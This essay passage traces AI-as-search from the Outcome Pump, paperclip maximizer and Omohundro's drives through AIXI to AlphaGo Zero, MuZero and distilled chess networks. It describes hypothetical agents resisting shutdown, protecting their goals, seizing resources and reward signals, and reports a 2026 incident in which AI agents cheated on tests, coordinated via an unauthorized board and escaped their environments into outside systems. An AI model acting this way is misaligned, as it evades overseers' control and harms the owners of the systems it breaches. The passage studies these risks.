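In the story, the user is in a wheelchair and their elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. The pump can't take instructions in English, so the user identifies her with a photograph and makes a reset less likely the farther she gets from the center of the building. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air. The pump also has an Emergency Regret Button, which makes a reset almost certain if the user presses it, but a burning beam crushes the user before they can. A future in which the user can't reach the button passes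 that part of the test just as well as one in which the user is happy.

If the user rules out explosions, the mother falls from a second-story window and breaks her neck. Yudkowsky lists other things the user would care about, such as whether she is burned or traumatized and whether the family dog dies in the rescue. A human rescuer wants her to live, and so never considers blowing up the building. The pump needs a separate instruction for every such judgment, and Yudkowsky concludes, "There is no safe wish smaller than an entire human morality."

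### A million invented futures

How badly the pump behaves depends on how demanding the test is. The invented numbers below divide a million equally likely futures according to what happens to the mother.

| What happens | Futures | Distance from center | Mother |
|---|---|---|---|
| She stays in the building | 994,000 | 0 meters | Dies |
| A rescuer carries her out | 5,000 | 30 meters | Lives |
| She falls from a window | 900 | 10 meters | Dies |
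| The gas main explodes | 95 | 80 meters | Dies |
| A rescuer carries her out and drives her away | 5 | 60 meters | Lives |

If the test is "mother is at least 50 meters from the center", 100 futures pass and she is alive in 5 of them. If the test is "mother is outside the building", 6,000 pass and she is alive in 5,005, or about 83%. Neither test requires her to survive, but she usually does under the milder one because the most common way out of a burning building is a rescue.

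Yudkowsky's user gave greater rewards for greater distance. With these numbers, an explosion becomes more likely than an ordinary rescue only if its chance of escaping a reset is more than about 53 times the rescue's. The story therefore depends on a steep reward for distance as well as an incomplete test. Yudkowsky's conclusion is too strong if it means that every simple wish probably ends in disaster. Still, the mild wish kills the user's mother one time in six, though she would have had only a 0.5% chance without the pump.

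Yudkowsky's *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008) proposed a way to measure how strongly a process selects outcomes:

Optimization power = −log₂ (outcomes ranked at least as high as the actual one ÷ all possible outcomes)

If one outcome in 1,024 is at least as good as the actual one, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimization power. By the pump's ranking, which uses distance, only 95 futures in a million are at least as good as the explosion, which gives 13.4 bits. By the user's ranking, which depends on whether the mother lives, all million are at least as good, which gives 0 bits.

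The measure leaves out effort. A commenter objected that it ignores the number of trials, which Newell and Simon cared about most. Opening a lock with 10,000 combinations counts as 13.3 bits, whether a burglar tries thousands of settings or listens for clicks and tries 40. Yudkowsky defined intelligence separately, as "efficient cross-domain optimization", so the number of bits alone does not measure intelligence. The result also depends on a baseline. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a review of several such proposals, assumes some default distribution of outcomes, such as what would happen if nobody acted. A rescue would count for fewer bits if firefighters were already at the door.

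### Paperclips and a mathematical proof

In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a superintelligence need not have humanlike motives. Its sole goal might be to make as many paperclips as possible, and it might resist any attempt to change that goal. Later in the paper, he imagined well-meaning programmers making a mistake in designing a goal system. The result could be a machine that turns first the Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

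Bostrom specified the test but not the generator or the limits. His definition of superintelligence covers anything that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, however it works. The paperclip story still relies on the picture of intelligence as search, because he assumed that the machine would judge its options by their consequences for its goal. He also used this assumption to argue that the machine would resist changes to its goal. A machine whose goal is to make paperclips predicts that it would make fewer of them if it had a different goal, so it keeps the one it has.

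He restricted this argument to machines with an explicit top goal, which he thought people might not have. He also recommended building such machines because a friendly goal would then be stable, but a bad goal would be stable for the same reason.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) argues that a limited goal, such as making a million paperclips, may be no safer than an unlimited one, because the machine can never be certain that it has counted correctly. Suppose success is worth 1 and nothing else has any value. Another inspection that raises the machine's confidence from 99.9% to 99.99% then adds 0.0009 to its expected score, so the machine builds the equipment for it, whatever else that destroys. The machine would stop if the test deducted 0.001 for each inspection, but somebody would have to include that deduction.

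A version of the story attributed to Marvin Minsky involves the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig report in the 2003 edition of their textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, that Minsky once suggested that a program designed to solve the hypothesis might take over all the Earth's resources to build more powerful supercomputers. The attribution is secondhand, and *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe*, an entry on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, says only that the idea "possibly originates" with him. In the entry's version, the machine converts the whole solar system into computing hardware.

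Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in 2012 that building software that only gives advice could avoid the outcomes in these stories. Google Maps, for example, scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. Karnofsky called such software a tool, as opposed to an agent, which carries out the plan with the highest score. Katja Grace's reading-group guide *Superintelligence 16: Tool AIs* reproduces the passage in which he made this argument.

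Bostrom replied that a powerful tool would have to search for solutions, and that this could go wrong in two ways. The search might find a solution that meets the user's formal criterion but that the user would never have wanted, as happens with the Outcome Pump. Sophisticated software might also plan how to carry out its search, and the best plan might begin with getting more computers and stopping people from interrupting, which would cause harm before the software had displayed anything.

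Grace questioned Bostrom's assumption that a powerful tool has to be a search process. A program could describe the major consequences of a person's existing plan, perhaps by transforming the input directly instead of comparing many candidates. She also pointed out that the risk of deception depends on what a tool searches for. A search for words that will cause the user to make many paperclips can favor deceptive ones, but a search for a plan that would produce many paperclips if somebody followed it doesn't favor plans that sound attractive. This answers part of Bostrom's first worry, but a user could still miss a harmful detail in a plan that wasn't designed to deceive.

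### Why different goals share subgoals

The Riemann machine and the paperclip maximizer have different goals, but both take over the Earth. In *The Basic AI Drives*, a paper published early the next year, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2007) argued that such convergence is general. He used "drive" for a tendency that will be present in a system unless something explicitly counteracts it.

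His main example was a robot that wants only to play and win chess, which he discussed in a talk in March 2008. As the transcript, Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), explains, the argument goes roughly like this:

- A robot that improves its own software will play better in every future game, so it has a strong reason to do so. If its designers put up barriers, it will treat them as problems to solve.
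- A badly chosen change could damage its goal along with its software, so it has reason to make its goal explicit and protect it.
- If somebody turns the robot off, it plays no more chess, so it has reason to prevent that.
- Space, time, energy and matter help with almost any goal, so it has reason to acquire more of them, and no reason of its own to care whom it hurts.

In terms of means-ends analysis, different goals share preconditions. Almost every plan requires the planner to be running and to have resources, so these become subgoals for almost any goal.

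Omohundro also used an argument from economics to explain why a system would come to have a consistent goal. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis can drive in circles forever, wasting fuel without ever being better off. A system that can modify itself has reason to remove such flaws, and Omohundro argued that it would end up maximizing expected utility. This argument is less persuasive than the one about subgoals, because a flaw does harm only in situations that trigger it. Omohundro himself allowed that a system would leave some flaws alone if removing them took too many resources.

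He said that none of this depended on whether the system used neural networks, theorem provers or any other design. It does depend on the system acting in the world to bring something about. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (2018), a post by Responsible Intelligent Systems on a Utrecht University blog, objected that a chess program's goal has meaning only within the search space that people defined for it, so the program can't set out to steal computers, because that isn't a chess move.

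The objection is right about actual chess programs such as Deep Blue, whose generators produced only legal moves. It doesn't apply to Omohundro's robot, which can act in the physical world. Even a program that can generate only certain kinds of candidates may find one that exploits its surroundings if it tests them on real equipment. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell described an experiment that used evolutionary search to find an electronic circuit that would oscillate. One successful circuit was a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. The search could change only the connections on a circuit board, but the test measured a real voltage, which could come from a source outside the circuit.

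### AIXI

Bostrom and Omohundro did not say how their machines would choose actions. The computer scientist Marcus Hutter did so in 2000 with AIXI, a mathematical definition of an agent that does as well as possible when it starts out knowing nothing about its environment. At each step the agent acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. At step k it chooses the action aₖ by this rule, in which square brackets show what each operation ranges over:

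aₖ = arg max[aₖ] Σ[oₖrₖ] … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] (rₖ + … + rₘ) × Σ[q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ] 2^(−ℓ(q))

| Part | Meaning |
|---|---|
| arg max[aₖ] | Choose the action that makes everything to the right as large as possible |
| Σ[oₖrₖ] | Add up over every observation and reward that might follow |
| … max[aₘ] Σ[oₘrₘ] | Do the same for each later step up to the last, m, assuming the best action each time |
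| rₖ + … + rₘ | The total reward from now until the last step |
| U | A universal computer, able to run any program |
| q | A program that might be producing everything the agent observes |
| U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ | Count only programs that, given these actions, produce exactly these observations and rewards |
| 2^(−ℓ(q)) | The program's weight, which halves with each extra bit of its length ℓ(q) |

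The last sum is a version of Occam's razor. AIXI considers every program that could explain its experience so far and gives more weight to the shorter ones. Suppose only two programs fit, one 3 bits long and the other 5, so their weights are 1/8 and 1/32. Action A earns a reward of 1 if the first program is correct, and action B earns 5 if the second is. Otherwise the reward is 0. Action A scores 1/8 × 1 = 0.125 and action B scores 1/32 × 5 ≈ 0.156, so AIXI chooses B, although the second program is only a quarter as likely as the first.

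The rest of the rule is a search tree like Shannon's for chess, with an uncertain environment in place of the opponent. AIXI needs no heuristics because it generates every sequence of actions and tests each by its expected reward. With ten possible actions and ten possible responses at each step, looking six steps ahead means considering a trillion sequences of actions and responses.

No computer, however fast, can run AIXI. Calculating the weights requires determining which programs produce the history AIXI has observed. Some programs run forever without producing their next output, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. A computer could keep finding programs that fit, but it couldn't determine when it had found them all, and another short one might change AIXI's choice.

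Hutter also defined a bounded variant, AIXItl, that a computer could run in principle. It considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most time t at each step. Each program proposes an action and estimates the reward it will obtain. AIXItl first searches for proofs that a program never overestimates its reward. At each step it then runs all the programs that have such a proof and takes the action proposed by the one with the highest estimate. Hutter proved that AIXItl does at least as well as any program with such a proof.

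The time for each step grows in proportion to t × 2ˡ. If programs are at most 100 bits long, about the space needed to store a twelve-letter word, and each takes a microsecond, one step could take about 40 quadrillion years. The initial search for proofs takes additional time.

AIXI evaluates outcomes only by reward. If it could seize control of its reward signal, it would have a strong reason to do so, and would then have no reason to continue the task the rewards were meant to encourage. But AIXI is a poor model of Omohundro's drive for self-protection. It considers only computable programs as explanations of the world, and because AIXI itself is uncomputable, none of those explanations can include it. It could learn that low rewards follow damage to certain hardware, but it can't represent the possibility that its own calculations will stop.

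### Putting the limits back

Newell and Simon's programs needed heuristics because computing power was limited. An unlimited search can test every candidate, so the quality of the generator no longer matters and the result depends on the test alone. There is also no reason to stop at the first candidate that passes, because the search can find the best one.

Real AI systems will always face limits, as Bostrom recognized when he described AI as "a quest to find shortcuts". The question is which conclusions still hold under those limits.

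As a rough illustration, suppose a planner examines some of the invented futures at random and can bring about whichever of those leaves the mother farthest from the building.

| Futures examined | Chance that the mother lives |
|---|---|
| 100 | 39% |
| 1,000 | 90% |
| 10,000 | 39% |
| 100,000 | Below 0.01% |

A planner that examines 100 futures usually fails because it finds no way out. One that examines 1,000 nearly always finds a rescue and usually does not find the explosion. Searching more futures than that makes the results worse. A limit on search can therefore protect people from a bad test, but only if it falls in the right range. Nobody choosing the limit would have this table to show them that range.

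Heuristics weaken even that protection. A planner with the heuristic that explosions move things a long way could find the gas main explosion in a few tries. If knowledge replaces search, as Newell and Simon argued, a more intelligent machine can reach an extreme solution without examining many candidates.

Limited searches do find solutions that nobody wanted. Bird and Layzell's radio is one example, and Yudkowsky gives another from biology. Some biologists had expected that if natural selection favored groups with small populations, individuals would evolve to restrain their breeding. When researchers imposed this kind of selection in the laboratory, it produced cannibals instead. The robot planner that breaks a vase needs only a few steps to do so. An incomplete test is therefore still dangerous when the search is limited, though the limits make it harder to predict how extreme the result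 will be.

A user could also limit the search deliberately. In the comments on *Using computers to find a cure*, an essay discussed below, its author suggests telling the Outcome Pump to accept either the user pressing a button marked "satisfied" or a die coming up six many times in a row. Ten sixes in a row happen about once in 60 million attempts. If every way of satisfying the user is much rarer than that, the pump will almost certainly produce the sixes and leave the world alone. The user could still press the button by accident or during a stroke, so the author also suggests a password and medical monitors.

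The argument about resources, by contrast, depends on scarcity. Minsky's machine takes over the planet because it is short of computing power. With unlimited computing power, it could try every possible proof of the Riemann hypothesis in order of length and would have no use for the Earth's computers. The paperclip maximizer would need steel however well it could think. Self-Aware Systems' *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), a short statement of Omohundro's argument, therefore starts from the fact that most goals require physical and computational resources.

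There is now some evidence of this from real systems. In August 2026, researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, examined an incident in OpenAI's tests of hacking ability. Some tasks were accidentally impossible to solve legitimately. More than 1,200 AI agents set up an unauthorized message board to coordinate their cheating, and hundreds broke out of their test environments and into outside computer systems. Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, said the agents had worked hard to get better internet access because it might be generally useful, with no specific plan for it. The incident supports Omohundro's conclusion much better than a story about a chess robot does, but it is weaker support for his explanation, because the agents had also learned from a vast amount of human writing, in which people often begin a project by gathering resources.

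Gwern's *Complexity no Bar to AI* disputes an argument skeptics sometimes make, that exponential growth in the computation required will keep AI too weak for these risks to matter. The argument ignores extra resources, improvements that reduce computation by a constant factor, and the large returns that a small advantage in intelligence may bring, according to Gwern. A machine can outdo people without finding the best possible plan, because people can't find it either.

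Stuart Russell offers a better ideal than AIXI for machines with limits. In *Defining Intelligence*, he describes the best program for a particular machine and range of environments, given that the machine "can only do a certain amount of computation before the world changes". This brings the scarcity of computation that Newell and Simon described back into the definition of intelligence. It doesn't fix the test, though, because the best possible program for a limited machine could still be the best at making paperclips.

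### Does somebody have to write the goal down?

Some critics accept that a powerful search could be dangerous but doubt that anyone would build one like those in the stories. *Using computers to find a cure*, posted on LessWrong, where Yudkowsky published many of his essays, presents what its author calls the mainstream view in computer science. On this view, typing "cure cancer" into a computer produces an error because no such command exists. An optimization algorithm doesn't come with a goal, or even with a set of things that a goal could refer to.

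A programmer would have to build a simplified model of human cells and then define a score for each chemical. The essay suggests multiplying the fraction of cancer cells that the chemical disrupts by the fraction of other cells that it leaves alone. For example, a chemical that disrupts 95% of cancer cells and 10% of other cells scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, while a poison that disrupts every cell scores 1 × 0 = 0. The algorithm then looks for the chemical with the highest score. It can't produce a plan to cure cancer by killing everyone, because the model contains cells and chemicals but no people.

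In the comments, the author used this to argue from the scarcity of computing power. Programmers restrict the model because searching a model of the whole world would be hopelessly slow. The restriction speeds up the search enormously and also removes most of the unwanted possibilities. On this view, the amount of computation that search requires, which worried Newell and Simon, is a reason to expect safer machines.

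One commenter suggested that some dangerous goals might be easier to formalize, such as finding a proof of a theorem using resources from the outside world. Another imagined a film in which the hero saves humanity by proving the theorem with pen and paper, after which the machine prints the proof and halts. A third thought the machine would keep going, because it could never be certain that its proof-checking hardware was sound. The author replied to the first commenter that such a machine would need an enormous model of the world, and that people would first find more profitable uses for that much computing power.

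This was a strong objection to the kind of software the author had in mind, but it has held up poorly as a prediction. People now give AI agents goals in ordinary language and let them use websites and other software, without writing a formal model of what the agents can affect. The agents in OpenAI's tests had access to much more than their tasks required.

The same development supports a different objection. Richard Loosemore's *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014) discusses an AI that is told to make people happy and forces everyone to take a drug that produces pleasure. By hypothesis the AI is brilliant, so it knows that people are begging it to stop and that its programmers never meant this. Loosemore argued that it could go ahead only if it reasoned from one literal statement of its goal and treated the conclusion as infallible, whatever the evidence against it. A machine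 that reasoned this badly, he said, would make similar mistakes about everything else and never become clever enough to be dangerous. He thought a more plausible AI would combine many weak constraints, much as a neural network does, so that no single statement could override the rest.

Rob Bensinger had already replied to this kind of argument in September 2013, in *The genie knows, but doesn't care*. An AI can get the facts about what people want right without having any goal that depends on them. The paperclip maximizer correctly predicts that people will object, but their objections don't count in its test. Programmers therefore have to make the system care about human wishes before it is clever enough to understand them fully. By the time it understands them, it will already have whatever goals the programmers gave it and will have reason to keep those goals.

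Yudkowsky made the same distinction in a preface he added to his essay in May 2024, because people were citing the Outcome Pump as proof that he had expected superintelligent machines to misunderstand human values. He wrote that the essay was about the complexity of the goal a machine would need to have, and that its central example was not an AI. *Value is complex and fragile*, a 2012 retelling, had blurred the distinction by saying that it was more accurate to imagine an advanced AI as an Outcome Pump than as a super-butler.

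Bensinger's reply refutes the claim that intelligence guarantees good behavior, but it leaves Loosemore's point about design largely intact. The stories show what happens when one short test completely controls a very powerful search, and a system whose choices depend on many learned constraints may not have such a test. Language models, which learn from human text, usually interpret requests sensibly, but their behavior doesn't always match what they can correctly state. When ChatGPT ran on GPT-4, it tended to rhyme even when a user asked for a poem that didn't, although it could correctly identify which of its words rhymed.

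## AlphaGo Zero and training a network to imitate its own search

Soar could turn the result of a search into a rule and skip that search the next time. In 2017 two research groups independently described a similar method for neural networks, called expert iteration. In this training loop, search improves on a network's choices, and the network then learns to imitate the search. The improved network guides the next search, which produces better choices for the network to imitate.

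Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, named the method and tried it on Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite edges with a chain of stones. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, applied it to Go with roughly 100,000 times as much computation. Their program, AlphaGo Zero, started with the rules of the game and random moves. Earlier versions of AlphaGo, including the one that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, had first learned from games between people.

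### One turn of the loop

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to control more of it than the other. AlphaGo Zero's network takes in the current board and the last few positions. It outputs a probability for each possible move, which makes it a policy network, and a value, which estimates how the game will end. The value ranges from −1, if the player to move is sure to lose, to 1, if that player is sure to win.

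The program then goes through these steps:

1. The network gives each legal move a probability.
2. A procedure called Monte Carlo tree search tries out sequences of moves. Each trial, or simulation, follows a path through positions already in the search tree until it reaches a new one. The network evaluates the new position, and the program uses the result to update its average score for every move on the path.
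3. After 1,600 simulations, the program counts how often it tried each move from the current position. The shares of the visits form a new set of probabilities, usually much better than the network's own.
4. The program plays a move, then does the same for the other side, until the game is over and the rules determine the winner.
5. Training adjusts the network so that its probabilities move closer to the visit shares and its values closer to the actual result.

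Monte Carlo tree search gets its name from older versions, which evaluated a position by playing random moves to the end of the game. Anthony and his co-authors still did this in Hex, but AlphaGo Zero used only its network's estimate of the position's value.

At each position along its path, a simulation chooses the move a with the highest total:

Q(s, a) + c × P(s, a) × √(Σ[b] N(s, b)) ÷ (1 + N(s, a))

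| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s | The position |
| a | The move under consideration |
| Q(s, a) | The average value of the positions that simulations have reached through this move |
| P(s, a) | The probability the network gave the move |
| N(s, a) | The number of simulations that have tried the move |
| Σ[b] N(s, b) | The number of simulations that have tried any move b from this position |
| c | A constant that sets how much the program explores |

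Everything after the plus sign is a bonus, which is large for moves the network assigns a high probability and shrinks as simulations visit them. As an invented example, suppose three moves have had 16 visits in total, so the square root is 4, and c is 1.

| Move | Network's probability | Visits | Average value | Bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.6 × 4 ÷ 11 = 0.22 | 0.32 |
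| B | 0.3 | 5 | 0.30 | 0.3 × 4 ÷ 6 = 0.20 | 0.50 |
| C | 0.1 | 1 | −0.20 | 0.1 × 4 ÷ 2 = 0.20 | 0.00 |

The network gave A a higher prior probability, but B has the higher average value so far, so the next simulation tries B. Suppose it finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns a value of −0.9. B's average falls to (5 × 0.30 − 0.9) ÷ 6 = 0.10 and its total to 0.28, so the simulation after that tries A.

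The network's probabilities serve as the heuristic in this search. The formula never rules out a move, because a neglected move's bonus grows as the program visits the others. During training, the program also mixed random noise into the probabilities for the current position, so that the search might try even moves to which the network gave very low probabilities.

Training then reduces a quantity called the loss:

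loss = (z − v)² − Σ[a] π(a) × log p(a) + k‖θ‖²

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| z | The result of the game for the player to move: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss |
| v | The value the network predicted |
| π(a) | Move a's share of the visits |
| p(a) | The probability the network gave move a |
| θ | All the network's adjustable numbers |
| ‖θ‖² | The sum of their squares |
| k | A small constant that discourages large numbers, so that the network fits accidents of the data less closely |

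Suppose the finished search visited A 400 times, B 1,120 times and C 80 times, for shares of 0.25, 0.70 and 0.05. With the network's probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the middle term is 1.09. It would fall to its minimum of 0.75 if the probabilities matched the shares. If the network predicted a value of 0.2 and the player went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Training adjusts θ in small steps to lower the total over many positions.

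A network can also be trained on a simpler target, the move the search finally chose. Anthony and colleagues compared this target with visit shares in Hex. The two networks predicted the search's choice about equally well, each missing it nearly half the time, but the one trained on visit shares was strong enough to win about 57% of games against the other. When two moves are almost equally good, their visit shares are close, so training penalizes the network only slightly for preferring the wrong one and puts more weight on decisions that matter.

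Silver and colleagues gave AlphaGo Zero no advice about good play, but they did supply the rules, the shape of the board and the fact that rotating or reflecting a position changes nothing important. They also had to choose which scoring rules to use. Human scoring is unclear if a game stops before the players have settled their boundaries, so they used rules that a program can apply to any final position. Those rules gave only a win or a loss, so training rewarded a win by half a point as much as a win by fifty.

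### How much the search adds

Researchers usually measure the strength of game-playing programs with Elo ratings, which predict the results between two players from the difference in their ratings. A player who is d points ahead should have an average score of 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)), where a win counts as 1 and a draw as ½.

| Rating difference | Expected score of the stronger player |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
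| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |
| 800 | 99% |

Ratings from separate groups of players are not directly comparable, because only differences within a group are meaningful. Silver and colleagues held a tournament among versions of AlphaGo at five seconds per move, and included AlphaGo Zero's network playing its most probable move without search.

| Player | Earlier achievement | Elo |
|---|---|---|
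| AlphaGo Zero | | 5,185 |
| AlphaGo Master | Beat top professionals 60–0 online | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Lee | Beat Lee Sedol 4–1 | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Fan | Beat the European champion in 2015 | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Zero's network alone | | 3,055 |

Search added 2,130 Elo points. The Elo formula implies that the network alone would win about one game in 210,000 against the full program. That rate is too low to check by playing, and the formula may not hold for such a large rating difference, but the full program is clearly far stronger.

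The bottom two rows compare AlphaGo Fan, which searched using 176 graphics processors, with AlphaGo Zero's network evaluating each position just once. The network is rated 89 points lower, so it should score about 37% against AlphaGo Fan. Within two years, a single network evaluation could provide most of the playing strength that had required a large search.

Anthony and his co-authors ran a cleaner test in Hex by comparing a network directly with the search it imitated. They began with a Monte Carlo tree search that ran 10,000 simulations per move without a network to guide it. After training, the network alone won 87 of 162 games against that search. When the researchers used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of games against the original. Doubling the number of simulations in the original search gave it a win rate of only 56% against the 10,000-simulation version.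 These results strongly support Newell and Simon's view that knowledge helps a problem solver more than extra search does.

Repeating the loop produced networks that comfortably beat the searches from earlier rounds. The final Hex program won 75% of its games against MoHex 1.0 when both ran 10,000 simulations. MoHex 1.0 was a former champion that used a hand-built method to prove that certain moves were not worth considering. A newer MoHex was about 250 points stronger on a larger board, so Anthony and his co-authors claimed only that their program was competitive with the best. The result in Go was clearer. After three days of training, AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee by 100 games to 0, and Google DeepMind (2017) called it "arguably the strongest Go player in history".

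### MuZero's learned model

AlphaGo Zero's search needs the rules of Go to work out the board position after each imagined move. Most real situations have no such rules. DeepMind's MuZero, which followed in 2019, learned a substitute for the rules.

One part of MuZero's network converts the current position, or the screen of a video game, into a list of numbers. Another part takes that list and a possible action, and predicts the next list and any immediate reward. A third part takes a list and produces move probabilities and a value. Monte Carlo tree search then works much as before, except that it moves between these lists instead of between board positions.

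MuZero's training requires only that these lists lead to good predictions of rewards, values and moves. They don't have to describe the board or the screen, so the model can lose anything that makes no difference to those predictions. STRIPS correctly predicted that its robot would break the vase but took no account of it. A robot with a model like MuZero's might not predict the breakage, because a vase that never affected its rewards would give it nothing to learn from.

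### Chess from a single look

If a network can absorb so much from search, a large enough one might not need search at all. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested this in chess in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, which first appeared under the bolder title *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search*.

"Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search" describes a network trained on 10 million games that people had played online. Stockfish 16, a very strong chess engine, first estimated the chance of winning after every legal move in every position. It spent a twentieth of a second on each move, which added up to about 24 years of computing for 15.3 billion estimates. The network, which had 270 million parameters, then learned to predict those estimates. This is distillation, which means training a network to give immediately the answer a slower process would reach. To play, the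 program used the network to score each legal move and chose the one with the highest score.

Memorization cannot explain the results, because nearly every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data. The network solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, each requiring a whole sequence of correct moves. In fast games on the website Lichess, its rating was 2,895 against people but only 2,299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues suggested that the gap arises because people resign lost games that a program would play on, because the two groups' ratings may not match, and because programs exploit the network's occasional tactical mistakes more effectively.

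They also ran a tournament that included AlphaZero, DeepMind's more general successor to AlphaGo Zero, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program based on AlphaZero. Both were trained by expert iteration. In the table, "policy" means playing the most probable move, and "value" means evaluating the position after each legal move and playing the move that leads to the best one.

| System | Without deeper search | With search |
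|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,777 (policy), 1,992 (value) | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,292 (policy), 2,418 (value) | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | 2,711 (Stockfish, its teacher) |

A program described as playing "without search" may still search one move deep. If it scores about 30 legal moves and picks the best, it is generating candidates and testing them, though it does not consider the opponent's replies. Only the policy players skip this comparison.

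The way the researchers labeled the training data also caused a flaw in the network's play. When Stockfish found a forced checkmate, they recorded a 100% chance of winning whether the mate was three moves away or five, which gave the network no basis for choosing the faster one. With no memory of its earlier plans, it could switch from one winning plan to another until it lost its winning position. To fix this, the researchers consulted Stockfish whenever the five best moves all seemed almost certain to win, so the program that played on Lichess did sometimes rely on search.

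Monroe, Eilender and colleagues (2026) went further in *Chessformer*, training a network on games that Leela had played against itself with search. The network reached a rating of 2,374 from a single evaluation, using about one fifty-sixth of the computation that Ruoss and colleagues' network needed for a move, and 2,466 when it evaluated every legal move. Its design represents each square of the board separately and adapts to how pieces move. Search was still useful with this stronger network. Used in Leela's search, the network added more than 100 rating points and helped Leela beat Stockfish in several tournaments.

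Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) point out in *Beyond Search-Imitation* that training a network to imitate a search is not quite the right way to prepare it to play without one. Visit shares are only a rough guide to the best move for a player who cannot look ahead, and such a player reaches different positions from those in games played with search. The researchers measured how often the Chessformer network found a forced checkmate without search.

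| Moves to checkmate | Solved |
|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% |
| 2 | 98.8% |
| 3 | 92.6% |
| 4 | 77.2% |
| 5 | 58.0% |

The need for more correct moves in a row explains little of the decline on longer mates. If the network made each move as reliably as it does in two-move mates, it would solve about 97% of five-move mates. It is much weaker at recognizing the start of a long combination, which is where calculating ahead would help most. In 71% of its failures on harder puzzles or the wider puzzle set, the correct move was its second choice. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines how learned preferences can override look-ahead inside such a network.

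Miłosz and his co-authors then trained the network on games it played against itself without search. Its accuracy on mates in four rose to about 81%, but its rating rose by only about 17 points, and they warn that picking the best of many training runs probably inflated even that gain. A copy trained on puzzles alone solved more puzzles than any other version but lost about 258 rating points, because the rest of its game, which puzzle accuracy does not measure, got worse. They also avoid the word "grandmaster", since nobody has tested these networks in slow games, where players have hours to think.

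### Replaced, compressed or moved into training?

Search adds hundreds of rating points in every comparison above, so these results do not show that networks have replaced it. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (September 2026) also reported a large gain from search, in an engine that ran on a single consumer graphics card. The engine's network was rated 1,658 on its own and 3,251 with 100,000 searches per move. Returns diminished, with the last tenfold increase in search adding only 137 points.

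"Compressed" is a better description, as long as the compression can be lossy. The Hex network matched 10,000 simulations in one pass, but Ruoss and colleagues' network fell about 400 points short of its teacher. A network keeps the short combinations but loses many of the long ones, and more search during play cannot always make up for these losses. The 2026 engine's developers distilled it into a much smaller network, which reached a rating of 2,873 with 100,000 searches per move. The original was rated about 240 points higher with 10,000.

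Much of the search has also moved into training. AlphaGo Zero's first three-day run produced 4.9 million games. If these averaged 200 moves, the program ran about 1.6 trillion simulations to train its network to choose good moves without searching. Search supplied nearly everything the network learned, so counting only the work done during a later game would wrongly make it look like an example of intelligence without search.

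| | AlphaGo Zero with search | Its network alone |
|---|---|---|
| Source of candidates | The rules supply legal moves and the network ranks them | The network gives every move a probability at once |
| Test | The network's value, or the rules if a simulated game has ended | No separate test during play |
| Limit | The number of simulations | One pass through the network |
| What the test leaves out | The margin of victory | The margin of victory, because training ignored it |

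Moving search into training makes a goal harder to change. If the scoring rules of Go changed, AlphaGo Zero's search could apply the new rules to the final positions it reached near the end of a game and adjust its choice of move. The network alone would keep playing for the old rules until somebody retrained it, just as Soar's learned rules preserved the flaws of an earlier scoring formula. The absence of a search tree in the program also does not show what the network computes internally. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) and other studies of chess networks have examined that question.

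### From board games to proofs

Expert iteration needs a way to tell good results from bad ones. A game's rules determine who won, and mathematics has an almost equally convenient test in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. The Logic Theorist's successors can therefore use a language model to propose steps, search for a sequence that passes Lean's check, and train the model on the proofs they find.

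*Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning* (2022) found that this loop of search and training solved more problems than proof search alone with the same total computation. Given a set of statements of varying difficulty, the model proved easy ones first and learned enough from them to prove harder ones. People still had to supply the statements, or a program to generate them, but did not have to supply proofs.

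In the same year, Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced STaR, the Self-Taught Reasoner, which applies a looser version of the loop to ordinary written reasoning. A language model writes out its reasoning and an answer, and is then trained on the attempts that reach the correct answer. When the model fails, it gets the correct answer as a hint and tries to write reasoning that leads to it. STaR has no search tree and filters attempts only by their answers, so bad reasoning that happens to reach the correct answer also becomes training data. Later reasoning models also learned from checked answers without a tree search.

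DeepMind's AlphaProof applied the full method to mathematics by combining a language model with AlphaZero's training algorithm. According to Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024), another model translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. AlphaProof then searched for a proof or disproof of each statement, and every success strengthened the model that proposed the steps.

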